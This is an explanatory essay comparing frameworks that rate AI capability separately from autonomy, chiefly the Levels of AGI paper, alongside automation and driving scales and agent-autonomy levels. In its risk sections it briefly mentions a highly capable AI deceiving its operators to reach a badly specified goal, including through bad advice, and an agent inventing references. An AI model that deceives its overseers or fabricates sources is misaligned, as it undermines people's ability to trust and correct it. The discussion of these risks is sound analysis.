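# Rating what an AI system can do apart from how independently it is allowed to act

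## Capability, autonomy and why some frameworks rate them separately

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Researchers, companies and policymakers have drawn up scales of levels to judge how close a given system is to AGI and what risks it brings. Some scales give a system a single rating, while others rate what it can do separately from how far it works without people. The best-known scheme with two ratings is in *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that most readers know as "Levels of AGI".

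A company might use the same large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, in two ways. A lawyer gives it twenty contracts and reads the summary it writes. Her colleagues connect it to the company's email, files and payment system and leave it to handle supplier invoices unsupervised over the weekend. The model would get the same score on a reading or arithmetic test in both jobs, because nobody retrained it between them. But a mistake in the summary wastes some of the lawyer's time, if she catches it, while a mistake with an invoice can send money to the wrong person before anyone is back at work.

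### The basic terms

Capability is what a system can do. Morris and colleagues divide it into performance, which is how well a system does a given task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a set standard. For all but the lowest levels, they compare the system only with people who have the relevant skill, so they would compare its English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A chess engine that beats every human has very high performance but hardly any generality. A capability level rates performance and generality together.

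Autonomy is how far a system works without human involvement, and an autonomy level rates this. Authors disagree about what to count, so a level number means little unless the reader knows whose scale it comes from. The everyday word also covers three things that can differ within the same system. Granted autonomy is how much independence a developer, a company or a user permits. Exercised autonomy is how independently the system actually acts. The invoice model, for instance, may have permission to pay any bill and still stop to ask about each one. Feasible autonomy is the most independence the system can have while still being capable of doing the job acceptably, and the company in the example may well have granted more than that.

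Affordances are the tools, accounts and permissions through which a system can affect the world. They are easily confused with autonomy because people tend to grant both at once. But a model can work alone all weekend with read-only access to one folder, or have access to the payment system while a clerk approves every transfer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates autonomy and affordances separately. It sorts an organisation's AI systems by risk, scoring each system from 1 to 3 on twelve properties. Autonomy is one of these. Two others are "action authority", which runs from read-only or advisory work to carrying out full transactions, and "system reach", which runs from one internal system to the systems of third parties. A single 3 puts the system in the high-risk tier, even if its average score is low. The lawyer's summariser would plausibly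 score 1 on autonomy, action authority and system reach, and the invoice model 3 on at least autonomy and action authority. None of the twelve properties measures how good the model is at its work, although an extension for coding assistants adds a check of capabilities.

An AI agent is a model combined with software that lets it plan and take actions in an environment. The invoice model is one; the summariser, on most readings, is not. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that the term has no agreed definition, and give examples from two leading companies. OpenAI calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A model that chooses its own steps but waits for approval before each one fits Anthropic's wording better than OpenAI's.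 The vagueness also causes practical problems. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how much it would do in response.

### Scales of automation before AGI

Engineers were arguing about how to divide work between people and machines long before language models. Fitts's well-known 1951 list sorted abilities by whether people or machines were better at them. It gave improvisation, inductive reasoning and judgment to humans, and speed, steady force and deduction to machines. Dividing work this way means comparing capabilities, so the division has to change whenever the machines' capabilities do. According to O'Reilly's textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, later international meetings never reached a consensus on a replacement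 for the list, perhaps because sensors and computers keep improving.

Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed how human operators remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. It proposed ten levels of automation to counter the popular view at the time that a system was either automated or not. At the lowest level, the human does everything. In the version that later authors usually reprint, the computer goes from offering a full set of options to narrowing them down to suggesting one over the next three levels. Halfway up the scale, it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the next level, it gives the human a limited time to veto, and at the level after that, it acts first and reports afterwards. At the top level, it decides everything and ignores the human.

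The ten levels rate how a decision is divided between a person and a computer, not how good the decision is. A computer with poor judgment is at level ten if nobody can overrule it, and one with excellent judgment is near the bottom if it only lists options. Critics objected that the scale gives designers no guidance on which level to choose, but according to O'Reilly's textbook, Sheridan and Verplank never intended it to.

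A single number is a coarse measure of how a person and a machine divide work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. In their model, each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has a profile of four levels, which can differ. The lawyer's summariser is high on analysis but close to zero on deciding and doing, which the lawyer handles herself, while the invoice model is high on all four.

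Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed a way to choose the levels, which Sheridan and Verplank had not. A designer first considers how a given type and level of automation affects the performance of the people involved, because automation changes their work and can require new coordination from them. The designer then considers, as secondary criteria, the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. Reliability is the nearest thing in the model to a measure of capability, but it is a reason for choosing a level rather than part of the level itself. The Levels of AGI paper later drew a similar distinction.

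The scale that most people have met is the one for cars, which SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, publishes as J3016. The September 2026 edition, SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), has new short descriptions of the six levels, with a warning that they do not replace the full definitions:

- Level 0: no driving automation.
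- Level 1: the system supports steering or speed, and the driver supervises continually and intervenes when needed.
- Level 2: the system supports steering and speed, with the same supervision.
- Level 3: the system drives under defined conditions, and a human must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction.
- Level 4: the system drives under defined conditions, with no need for a human to take over to mitigate risk.
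- Level 5: the system drives under all conditions in which humans can drive.

The standard refers to the task as the dynamic driving task. ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, explains this as the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic, excluding strategic decisions such as where to go. The "defined conditions" are the system's operational design domain, which can limit it to certain areas, traffic conditions, speeds or types of road.

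SAE assigns levels to features rather than vehicles, so one car can have features at several levels, and its level at any moment is that of the feature in use. This resembles the example of the company with one model and two jobs. The level is also based on the role the design gives each party, regardless of what they actually do. If a driver stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on, they are still the driver and the feature is still Level 1. In the terms used above, the standard classifies something like granted autonomy, and a neglectful driver can let the car exercise more autonomy than it was granted.

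The driving levels mix autonomy with capability, though people often cite them as a pure scale of autonomy. From Level 3 to Level 4, the human's role changes because nobody has to stand ready to take over any longer. From Level 4 to Level 5, the human's role stays the same, since neither level needs a human driver, but the system can handle a wider range of conditions. That range is a kind of generality, so the top step of the scale is a step in capability. Mixing the two does little harm in a scheme that covers only driving, but it matters more when people apply the idea to systems that might do almost anything.

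### Definitions of AGI with and without autonomy

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires both capability and autonomy. A system that outperformed people at nearly every job, but only on request and with someone checking each step, would not qualify because it lacks autonomy.

Mustafa Suleyman proposes a related milestone, "artificial capable intelligence", that also involves independence. His test is to give a system $100,000 and see whether it can turn the money into $1 million over several months. The system would need an account to hold the money and permission to spend it. The result would depend on skill, autonomy and affordances together, so it would be unclear after a failure which of them was lacking.

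Other definitions leave autonomy out. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, described a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Murray Shanahan's definition requires a system that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the chatbots of that year were already AGIs, because generality is what counts and the chatbots could discuss and attempt almost anything. Those chatbots mostly acted only when prompted, so they could qualify as AGI on this view and still fall far short of the charter's standard for autonomy, however well their work compared with a human's.

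Morris and colleagues review nine such proposals, including all of these, and side with those that consider only capability. One of the six principles they draw from the review is to focus on potential, not deployment. They argue that a system that has demonstrated the required tasks at the required standard should count as AGI, whether or not anyone puts it to work. If AGI were defined by how many workers it had replaced, for example, a system would have to be released before it could qualify, and the result would also depend on laws, social acceptance and safety worries. Defining AGI by whether it could replace those workers avoids this. The argument is good as far as measurement goes, since otherwise a change in employment law could stop a system from counting as AGI even if its capabilities stayed the same.

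The principle about deployment does not by itself settle how to treat autonomy, because a system can work autonomously without being deployed. A laboratory could let a system work alone for a month in a sealed test environment, and a definition could require success in that test without violating the principle. The Levels of AGI paper keeps autonomy out of the capability rating by also treating the degree of independence as something that designers and users choose. On this view, more capable systems make more independent ways of working possible, and people then decide which to adopt. The paper therefore has one scale for performance and generality and a second for autonomy.

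The line between capability and autonomy blurs in places. Morris and colleagues count knowing when to ask a human for help among the abilities a system needs for generality. That ability is also a large part of what makes it sensible to leave a system alone, so the capability rating already includes some of what supports autonomy. When they fit earlier definitions onto their own scale, they match OpenAI's definition to a high level of performance because of its threshold for replacing labour, but the scale has no place for the words "highly autonomous". Readers can also accidentally recombine the two ratings. Liu and colleagues describe Levels of AGI as a scheme in which autonomy is "a central axis of both capability and risk", although Levels of AGI deliberately gives autonomy its own axis.

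### A single ladder

According to press reports in July 2024, OpenAI tracks its progress on a five-step scale: chatbots, which converse; reasoners, which solve problems at a human level; agents, which take actions; innovators, which help with invention; and finally organisations, meaning AI that can do the work of an organisation.

The steps do not all measure the same thing. Going from chatbots to reasoners is a gain in skill. Going from reasoners to agents is partly a gain in skill, since carrying out a long series of actions is hard, but someone must also give the system tools and let it use them. Going from agents to innovators is another gain in skill. Organisations combine great breadth with, presumably, very little human involvement.

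In the lawyer's window, the company's model counts as a chatbot, or as a reasoner if it is good enough. Over the weekend, with the payment system attached, it counts as an agent. Its rating has risen by at least one step, though the model itself hasn't changed. The opposite problem would arise with a system that can produce new mathematical proofs but has no tools and answers only when a mathematician asks. Its skill would place it with the innovators, but it has never been an agent, which is the step below.

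A defender of the single scale can answer that such cases are rare or short-lived. Companies build capable models to put them to work, so skill and independence will tend to rise together. One number is also far easier to explain to a board or a minister than two. Morris and colleagues say that their autonomy levels correlate with their capability levels. If the correlation were perfect, the second rating would be redundant.

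The case for separate ratings depends largely on whether capability and autonomy can vary independently. Combining high capability with low autonomy seems easy. The lawyer does it by giving a capable model no means of acting. Whether low capability can go with high autonomy depends on the kind of autonomy. A thermostat runs unattended all winter with almost no capability, and a company can grant a weak model as much independence as it likes. But capability may set a firm limit on feasible autonomy, which is how independently the model can work and still do a hard job acceptably.

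The other question is whether rating capability and autonomy separately helps people assess risk better than a capability rating alone. Morris and colleagues claim that it does. The risks they consider are misuse, where people do damage with a system; misalignment, where a system pursues aims that the people in charge of it did not intend; and structural risk, which comes from a system's wider effects on society, such as mass unemployment. The invoice model is plausibly more dangerous than the summariser. But when the company set the model to work on invoices, it both removed the person who checked the output and connected the payment system, and most of the danger might come from the payment system.

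## The Levels of AGI framework and its six autonomy levels

Morris and colleagues put the Levels of AGI paper online in November 2023, published it at a large machine-learning conference in 2024 and revised it again in September 2025. In the 2023 abstract, they hoped the framework would, like the levels of automated driving, provide a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. They later dropped the comparison to automated driving from the abstract.

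### The capability table

The capability table crosses performance with generality. Performance runs from 0 to 5:

- Level 0, No AI.
- Level 1, Emerging: as good as an unskilled human, or somewhat better.
- Level 2, Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 3, Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
- Level 4, Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile.
- Level 5, Superhuman: better than every human.

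The framework classes systems as either narrow or general. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, rates as Superhuman Narrow AI because it beats the world's top scientists at that one task. The image generator DALL-E 2 rates as Expert Narrow AI because it made better pictures than most people can draw, but had failings such as hands with the wrong number of fingers. A system that was both superhuman and general would be artificial superintelligence (ASI). Morris (2024) explained in *Levels of AGI*, her summary of the paper, that the language models of the time counted only as Emerging AGI, although they reached Competent or even Expert performance on some tasks.

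Older accounts call Level 4 "Virtuoso". Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) renamed it "Exceptional", which they thought described the level better, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. The revised Levels of AGI paper uses the new name. Unlike renaming a level, moving a threshold would be harmful. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores definitions of AGI on how well they could settle a dispute, gives the framework only partial credit on this point because it has no fixed procedure for changing its levels or benchmarks.

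The percentiles also look more exact than they are. Morris and colleagues do not propose a test, and they leave open which tasks count towards generality and what share of them a system must pass. They first suggest that passing "the majority" of a future benchmark would be enough for practical purposes, then that the share will probably be "a very high percentage". A system that passed 60 percent would be general by the first standard but not the second. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the 2023 framework, proposes a list of cognitive abilities to test, on the grounds that existing efforts miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. For now, calling a system Competent or Expert AGI is more a judgement than a measurement, and the autonomy table starts from such judgements.

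Even a good test would have to account for how people use the system. Morris and colleagues thought that DALL-E 2 might be Expert in theory but only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that produced its best results. They want benchmarks to approximate what people get from a system in use. This is hard to reconcile with their principle of judging potential rather than deployment, because a better prompt interface could raise the rating of an unchanged model.

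### The six autonomy levels

The autonomy table describes the AI's role when it works with a person. Morris and colleagues contrast this with the older scales of Sheridan, Verplank and Parasuraman, which they call computer-centric because those scales measure how much control a designer hands over to the computer.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Examples | Capability said to unlock it | Example risks |
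|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | Sketching with a pencil; typing in a text editor | None | Those that already exist |
| 1: AI as a Tool | The human fully controls the task and uses AI for mundane sub-tasks | Checking grammar; translating a sign with an app | Possible: Emerging Narrow AI. Likely: Competent Narrow AI | De-skilling; disruption of established industries |
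| 2: AI as a Consultant | The AI has a substantive role, but only when a human invokes it | Summarising a set of documents; generating code | Possible: Competent Narrow AI. Likely: Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust; radicalisation; targeted manipulation |
| 3: AI as a Collaborator | Human and AI are equals and coordinate goals and tasks | Training with a chess program; socialising with an AI personality | Possible: Emerging AGI. Likely: Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating the AI as a person; rapid social change |
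| 4: AI as an Expert | The AI drives the work; the human gives guidance and feedback or does sub-tasks | Advancing scientific discovery, as in protein folding | Possible: Exceptional Narrow AI. Likely: Expert AGI | Society-wide ennui; mass loss of jobs; decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5: AI as an Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Autonomous personal assistants | Likely: Exceptional AGI or ASI | Misalignment; concentration of power |

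Some of the names are confusing. "Expert" refers to a percentile in the capability table and a role in the autonomy table, so an Expert AGI can work as a Tool. "Agent" at Level 5 means a fully autonomous system, which is much narrower than the usual sense of "AI agent". Lassiter and Bent warn in a note to their copy of the table that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. Morris and colleagues still mark the Level 5 example "not yet unlocked" in the 2025 revision, but whether that remains true depends on how one classifies the agents that companies have released since.

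The lawyer's summariser is at Level 2, for which the paper gives summarising documents as an example. The invoice model is harder to place. It drives the work, as at Level 4, but nobody gives it guidance or feedback over the weekend, so Level 5 is closer.

Some of the paper's examples don't fit their definitions well. Protein folding illustrates Level 4, where the AI drives the interaction. But a biologist who submits a protein's sequence to AlphaFold and gets back a structure has used it for one substantive job, which sounds like Level 2. The table also puts people who consume most of their entertainment through a recommender system at Level 2, although such a system typically keeps choosing what to show without a new request each time. The protein example seems to be rated by how much the AI contributes rather than by who directs the work. Anyone applying the scale to a new product will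 have to decide which of these matters, and two careful people could disagree by two levels.

### What unlocking means

Morris and colleagues write that increasing capabilities "unlock new interaction paradigms, but do not determine them". A system's capabilities limit the autonomy levels at which it would work acceptably. Its designers and users choose among those levels, weighing safety among other things, and they need not choose the highest.

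The autonomy table starts from each level and lists the capabilities that unlock it. It is more useful to a designer the other way round. For general systems, and assuming that more capable systems keep the lower levels open, it gives:

- Emerging AGI: Levels 0 to 2, and possibly 3.
- Competent AGI: Levels 0 to 3.
- Expert AGI: Levels 0 to 4.
- Exceptional AGI and ASI: all six levels.

Greater capability therefore makes more autonomy levels available without removing any. Under the framework, the owner of an Exceptional AGI can still choose to run it as a Tool.

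"Possible" and "likely" refer to the chance that people will successfully deploy and adopt a system at the given autonomy level. A translation app with the skill of an unskilled human might find some users as a Tool, while one as good as the median skilled translator probably would. Morris and colleagues call the entries predictions. They don't give probabilities for the two words or data on how systems at each level have fared, so the table is best read as informed opinion.

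The reference to adoption also makes unlocking slightly different from feasible autonomy. A system could be good enough to run a clinic but not be adopted there because patients refused it or the law forbade it. Under the literal definition, a new law could therefore lock a level that had been unlocked, even if the system had not changed. Morris and colleagues kept social acceptance out of the capability rating for this kind of reason, but the unlocking column still depends on it.

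An unlocked level is a prediction about what will work, not a permission. The company with the invoices may well have given an Emerging AGI the independence of Level 5, several steps above what the table predicts will work. The framework implies that this will probably go badly, but it has no rule against it. A later scheme, *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), sets a maximum autonomy level for each capability level. Its lowest capability level, which covers pattern-recognition models, is limited to A1 on the scheme's own autonomy scale. Capability in that scheme "informs—but does not determine" the level that an organisation allows. This is close to what Morris and colleagues wrote, except that the later scheme's upper limit is a governance rule rather than a forecast.

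### Why narrow systems need higher performance

According to the table, an AI consultant is likely to succeed if it is either an Expert Narrow AI or an Emerging AGI. That seems odd, because an Expert Narrow AI is at the 90th percentile of skilled adults and an Emerging AGI is roughly as good as an unskilled person.

Morris and colleagues explain this by the unevenness of general systems. A narrow system is rated on the work it does, but a general system's rating has to hold across a wide range of tasks, so it can be low even if the system is very good at some of them. An Emerging AGI might be at Level 2 or even Level 3 in certain tasks and can unlock a higher autonomy level for those tasks. If the lawyer's model summarises contracts as well as an Expert Narrow AI would, she can use it as a consultant for contracts, even if it does badly at geometry.

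The explanation is convincing, but it makes the overall rating less useful. If an autonomy level depends on performance at a particular task, a designer needs to know how well the model does that task, and "Emerging AGI" is a poor guide to that. The same model might be a good consultant on contracts and a poor one on tax. Its workable autonomy levels differ from job to job, which a table with one entry per capability level cannot show.

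Generality might matter in its own right at the higher levels. Morris and colleagues suggest that the Collaborator, Expert and Agent levels may work well only if the system has strong metacognitive and social abilities, such as learning when to ask for help and modelling what another person knows or wants. But they also list Expert Narrow AI as likely to unlock Collaborator. Their example is a chess program, which can be a good training partner without understanding its opponent's feelings. Strictly requiring the metacognitive and social abilities would rule out that example, though Morris and colleagues say only that they "may" be needed.

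The highest autonomy level that the table gives a system can also depend on whether an assessor calls the system narrow or general. Consider a system that performs at the 90th percentile in law, accounting and programming but cannot do much else. If the assessor calls it narrow, its highest level is Collaborator. If the assessor calls it general, AI as an Expert, one level higher, becomes likely too, although the system's abilities are the same. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes five grades of generality instead of two categories, from mastery of a single task to the full range of human cognitive tasks.

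### One system in a school, a clinic and a laboratory

Suppose three institutions buy access to the same Expert AGI, a model that matches or beats 90 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. According to the table, Autonomy Levels 0 to 4 are all likely to be workable for it.

The school has pupils write their history exam by hand with all devices off, which is Level 0. The system could write a better essay than almost any pupil, but the teacher couldn't use that essay to judge what the pupils have learned. The school might well use the system at Level 1 or 2 for other lessons.

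In the clinic, a doctor examines a patient, forms her own view and then asks the system whether she has missed a likely diagnosis. The system answers and waits for the next question, so it is at Level 2. The clinic could go further and let the system lead the consultation while the doctor does the physical examination. The clinic might decide against this because the doctor is legally responsible for the treatment, or because the harm from a wrong diagnosis would outweigh the time saved. The table's warning about over-trust applies here, because a system this good would be right so often that the doctor might stop checking its answers.

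The laboratory uses the system at Level 4 to search for new battery materials. The system reads the literature, picks which compounds to try next and interprets the results. The chemists mix and test the compounds, and tell the system when a plan looks unpromising. Level 5 would mean leaving the programme entirely to the system. The table does not list Level 5 as possible for an Expert AGI, though the laboratory's director could still try it.

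Morris and colleagues argue that people should keep the lower autonomy levels available however capable AI becomes. They give four reasons for sometimes using no AI, and illustrate them with cars. Even when vehicles can drive themselves everywhere, someone may want a car without automation to teach a learner (education), drive for pleasure (enjoyment) or give a licence exam (assessment). People may also need one when the sensors fail or the weather is extreme (safety).

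Technical progress would not remove education, enjoyment or assessment as reasons for a human to drive, because each requires that a human does the driving. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make a similar argument in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* for agents that leave some of the work to the user, because people learn a language by practising it and miss that practice if the AI translates everything. The safety example is different because a car whose sensors are blinded by a blizzard cannot drive itself well, so the driver is not turning down a workable higher level. The clinic's choice is a clearer example of keeping to a lower level for safety when a higher one would work.

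### Risks by row

Morris and colleagues claim that rating capability and autonomy together clarifies risk, and they support this by observing that risk depends heavily on the interface, task, scenario and user. But their autonomy table falls short of this claim, because it lists a few risks for each autonomy level regardless of the system's capability.

"Levels of AGI" also links risks to capability levels. An Expert AGI brings economic disruption and job losses, but makes fewer of the mistakes expected from an Emerging or Competent AGI. Extreme risks become most likely with Exceptional AGI and ASI, for example because a system that outperforms its operators might deceive them to reach a badly specified goal. At the lower levels, most of the risk comes from what people do with the system.

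The paper lists risks for capability and risks for autonomy, but none for combinations of the two. Five performance levels, two values of generality and six autonomy levels make sixty combinations. Many would never occur, but listing risks for a few would be enough to test the claim. The two lists also overlap where capability and autonomy rise together. Job losses appear at both Expert AGI and Autonomy Level 4, which Expert AGI unlocks, and misalignment appears at both the top capability levels and Autonomy Level 5. The lists therefore don't show whether capability or autonomy causes these risks.

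The informative cases are those where one rating is high and the other low. An Exceptional AGI that only answers questions is at autonomy Level 2, where the listed risks are over-trust, radicalisation and manipulation. But a misaligned system could also deceive its operators through bad advice, so misalignment is a risk there too. The most obvious danger with an Emerging AGI that pays invoices on its own is that it will make a mistake. This is a risk of low capability, but no row of the autonomy table lists it. Determining whether the same model is more dangerous at a higher autonomy level requires evidence from outside the paper.

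Many of the listed risks are also too broad for someone choosing a level. At Level 4, the laboratory's safety officer would find ennui, mass unemployment and the decline of human exceptionalism. These might follow if much of society used AI in this way, but they don't help her decide whether the system should be free to choose a toxic reagent. Morris and colleagues call the entries examples and say that the risks at each capability level still need a more complete analysis. They give a good reason for making a joint assessment and sketch what one might contain.

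### What Level 5 takes for granted

The other autonomy levels describe how the human and the AI divide the work, but Level 5 also assumes something about the system itself. Morris and colleagues write that their definition implies a system that can "act in an aligned fashion without continuous human oversight" and can determine when to consult humans. A company can decide to stop supervising a model, but that decision does not make the model aligned or able to determine when to ask for help.

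A misaligned system that runs unsupervised therefore has no clear place in the table. It does not meet the implied conditions of Level 5, but no human guides it as at Level 4. The invoice model has the same problem if it always fails to identify when it needs human input. Both would be at the top of a scale of granted autonomy.

The assumption also conflicts with the table's entry for risk. Misalignment is the first risk listed at Level 5, although a system at that level is aligned by definition. A charitable reading is that people may believe they have a Level 5 system when they don't, and find out only after they stop watching it. That danger is serious, but it comes from granting full autonomy to a system that does not qualify for it. The framework could describe this danger more easily if Level 5 meant only that nobody supervises the system, and if alignment and the ability to ask for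 help were moved to the column for what unlocks the level. Knowing when to ask for help already counts towards generality in the capability table, so it would not be a new requirement.

Autonomy Level 5 also has no clear place for self-driving cars. In the paper, a vehicle that can drive itself everywhere would probably be an Exceptional or Superhuman Narrow AI. It seems fully autonomous because it would need no human driver, but the table lists only general systems for Level 5. The car could be placed at Level 4 on the grounds that the passenger still gives guidance by naming a destination. By that standard, though, a personal assistant that takes its goals from its owner would also be at Level 4, and the table would lose its only example of Level 5.

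A single scale may also be the wrong way to rate autonomy. Morris and colleagues cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who argues that high automation can coexist with high human control, and they call his view compatible with theirs. But their levels run from a human who does everything to an AI that is fully autonomous, with control passing to the AI along the way. A system that does all the work in a factory while an engineer can redirect any part of it at any moment has no obvious level, because it is both highly automated and under firm human control.

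### Correlated, unlocked or determined

Morris and colleagues write that the autonomy levels "are correlated with" the capability levels, but they don't mean that capability determines autonomy. They make this clear in their discussion of interfaces and again in their conclusion, where they describe autonomy levels as "unlocked, but not determined by" progress in capability. Morris's own summary uses the word "determines", but there it means that capability and interaction together determine risk.

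Several later authors also distinguish capability from autonomy. Feng and colleagues cite the Levels of AGI paper for the claim that capabilities "may influence" autonomy, and treat autonomy as something a developer can also design separately. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes the framework's autonomy levels as a separate dimension that plays no part in the performance and generality rating.

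Other summaries lose some of it without using the word "determined". Lassiter and Bent write that the autonomy levels correlate with the levels of generality, which leaves out performance, and that systems achieve higher autonomy as capabilities progress. "Achieve" makes autonomy sound like a result of technical progress rather than a choice. *Researchers propose a taxonomy for artificial general intelligence AGI*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, correctly reports that higher performance can unlock higher autonomy, but then says that safe, fully autonomous vehicles may need Level 4 AGI, whereas the paper's current text classifies them as narrow systems. This mistake would lead people to wait for general intelligence before expecting or regulating high autonomy.

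The word "correlated" can mislead even when it is quoted accurately. The table pairs each capability level with the highest autonomy level likely to work, and Morris and colleagues predict that the two will rise together. The table has no data on how much autonomy people actually grant. If schools, clinics and companies often choose a level below the highest workable one, or recklessly go above it, the correlation between capability and autonomy in use could be much weaker than the table suggests.

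## What different authors mean by an autonomy level

Morris and colleagues number their autonomy levels by the AI's role when it works with a person. Other authors often use their levels to rate something else. An autonomy level can describe the role a system's design gives the human, the permission someone has granted the system, the behaviour an observer sees, or the system's ability to manage alone.

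### One agent, four ratings

Suppose a software firm sells an agent that pays invoices. The firm sets the human's role by designing the agent so that a clerk approves each payment. The company that buys it soon tires of this and gives the agent permission to pay bills under $500 without a signature. The agent's behaviour differs from its permission, since in the first month it still stops to ask about a third of these small bills. An auditor then tests the agent's ability by running it alone on last year's invoices, and finds that it handles repeat bills well but often pays new suppliers twice.

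Someone who asks how autonomous this agent is could get four different correct answers. The brochure describes a human approving payments, the company's settings require approval only for large bills, the activity log shows that the agent also asked about many small ones, and the audit suggests that a person should check every new supplier.

Permission, behaviour and ability correspond to granted, exercised and feasible autonomy. The role a system's design gives the human differs from permission because the design determines which controls exist. A company can tell its clerks to take over whenever the agent goes wrong, but they can't if the developer never built a way to do it.

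Few published scales give "autonomy level" a single meaning. Lassiter and Bent sort the scales by whether they are based on the agent's task performance, the agent's role or the user's role. They also give a measure of behaviour, the human intervention rate, which is the share of tasks in which a supervisor has to step in to approve, undo or correct something. A related measure is total interventions divided by total steps. If a clerk approves one payment in each of ten tasks, and each task takes fifty steps, the intervention rate is 100 percent, but only 2 percent of steps involve an intervention. Someone could therefore use the same log to claim either close supervision or near independence.

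### The user as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer

Feng and colleagues rate an agent's autonomy by how far its developer has designed it to work without its user. Their five levels describe what is left for the user to do. To show that a developer can choose the level, they imagine one agent and keep its model, tools, environment and the user's request fixed. The model can operate a computer by reading the screen and clicking. Its tools let it navigate programs, browse the web, run code and write documents, and the agent shares a Windows or Mac computer with the user. The user asks for help working out how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

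At Level 1, the user is an operator. She breaks the request into steps herself, and the agent helps with whichever step she is on. It suggests queries when she opens a search engine, summarizes a report when she clicks a button, and offers to complete her code when she opens an editor to chart some data. It can suggest actions, but it carries them out only after she agrees, and it leaves subjective judgements to her, such as which source is more reliable. Feng and colleagues place Microsoft Copilot at this level.

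At Level 2, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and divides up the work. She gives the agent the reports to read and keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis for herself. The two work in parallel. When the agent reaches an article behind a paywall, it tells her, and she decides to skip it. Both put their findings in a shared document, where she can change anything the agent has written. If she sees it repeating a search or inventing references, she can take over its work immediately.

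At Level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, but asks for her knowledge and preferences along the way. On a research project, it might propose to review the literature, read a few works closely, write research questions and find data to answer them. If she would rather see the questions before it looks for data, it drops that step from the plan. Later it might ask her which areas deserve a closer look and whether its references are reliable. She can comment, pause the agent and have it redo a step, but she may have no way to edit its output or take control. Google's Gemini Deep Research is an example of a Level 3 agent.

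At Level 4, the user is an approver. Before the agent starts, she can specify which actions need her approval. The agent shows her its plan but does not ask for her opinion. It chooses the sources and datasets itself, and contacts her when it needs a password or a key for an analysis tool. If she won't provide the key, it changes the analysis to avoid that tool. Before writing the report, it asks her to confirm that the format should be a casual document in bullet points. A Level 3 agent might instead have asked what she wanted from the report. Feng and colleagues place Devin, a software-engineering agent, at Level 4.

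At Level 5, the user is an observer. She makes the request and gets a finished report with code and charts. While the agent works, she can read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but she cannot give it any input. When the agent meets an obstacle, it keeps trying solutions or changes its approach. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow exceptions for closed test environments and for work so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse.

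The levels are fairly easy to check in a product because each one requires certain controls. A Level 2 agent, for example, needs a way to hand work over in both directions, and a Level 4 agent needs a way to ask for approval. But the scale combines who plans the work with whether the user can take it over. A coding agent might plan and work for an hour while the programmer can still edit its files. Its planning would put it at Level 3, but the programmer's ability to take over would put it at Level 2.

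Feng and colleagues sketch the five versions but do not build or test them. Their example shows that a developer could reasonably design any of the five around one model, but not how good the report would be at each level.

They also sometimes use levels to describe something other than the role designed for the human. They propose certificates that would cap the level at which an agent may operate, which is closer to permission. They also propose a test to find the least help an agent needs to succeed, which is closer to ability. The same agent could have a different level under each of these meanings.

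### An agent that runs alone but can do little

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" loosely for whatever prompts an action, so that the word can apply to software. In practice, an agent's agency depends largely on its tools, so the term overlaps heavily with "affordances".

Their example is an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It runs continuously in the background of an application, processing large numbers of calculations without supervision. It has high autonomy because no user is involved, but low agency because it can only calculate. Another agent has more agency because it can change things through its many tools, but less autonomy because it often asks its user for feedback or approval before going on.

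A developer can therefore limit an agent either by requiring approvals or by taking tools away.

Feng and colleagues do not divide agency into levels. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, add five, intended for public bodies and other regulated organisations:

- Level 1: the agent works only with the text it receives.
- Level 2: it uses safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields.
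- Level 3: it reads outside sources but cannot change them.
- Level 4: it makes changes that people can cheaply undo, such as drafts.
- Level 5: it makes changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

In this scheme, an action's reversibility is part of agency, regardless of who authorises the action. A payment is equally hard to recover whether a clerk approved it or the agent made it alone. If the agent instead writes the payment to a pending list, its agency falls from Level 5 to Level 4 until someone releases the money, even though the model and its instructions are the same.

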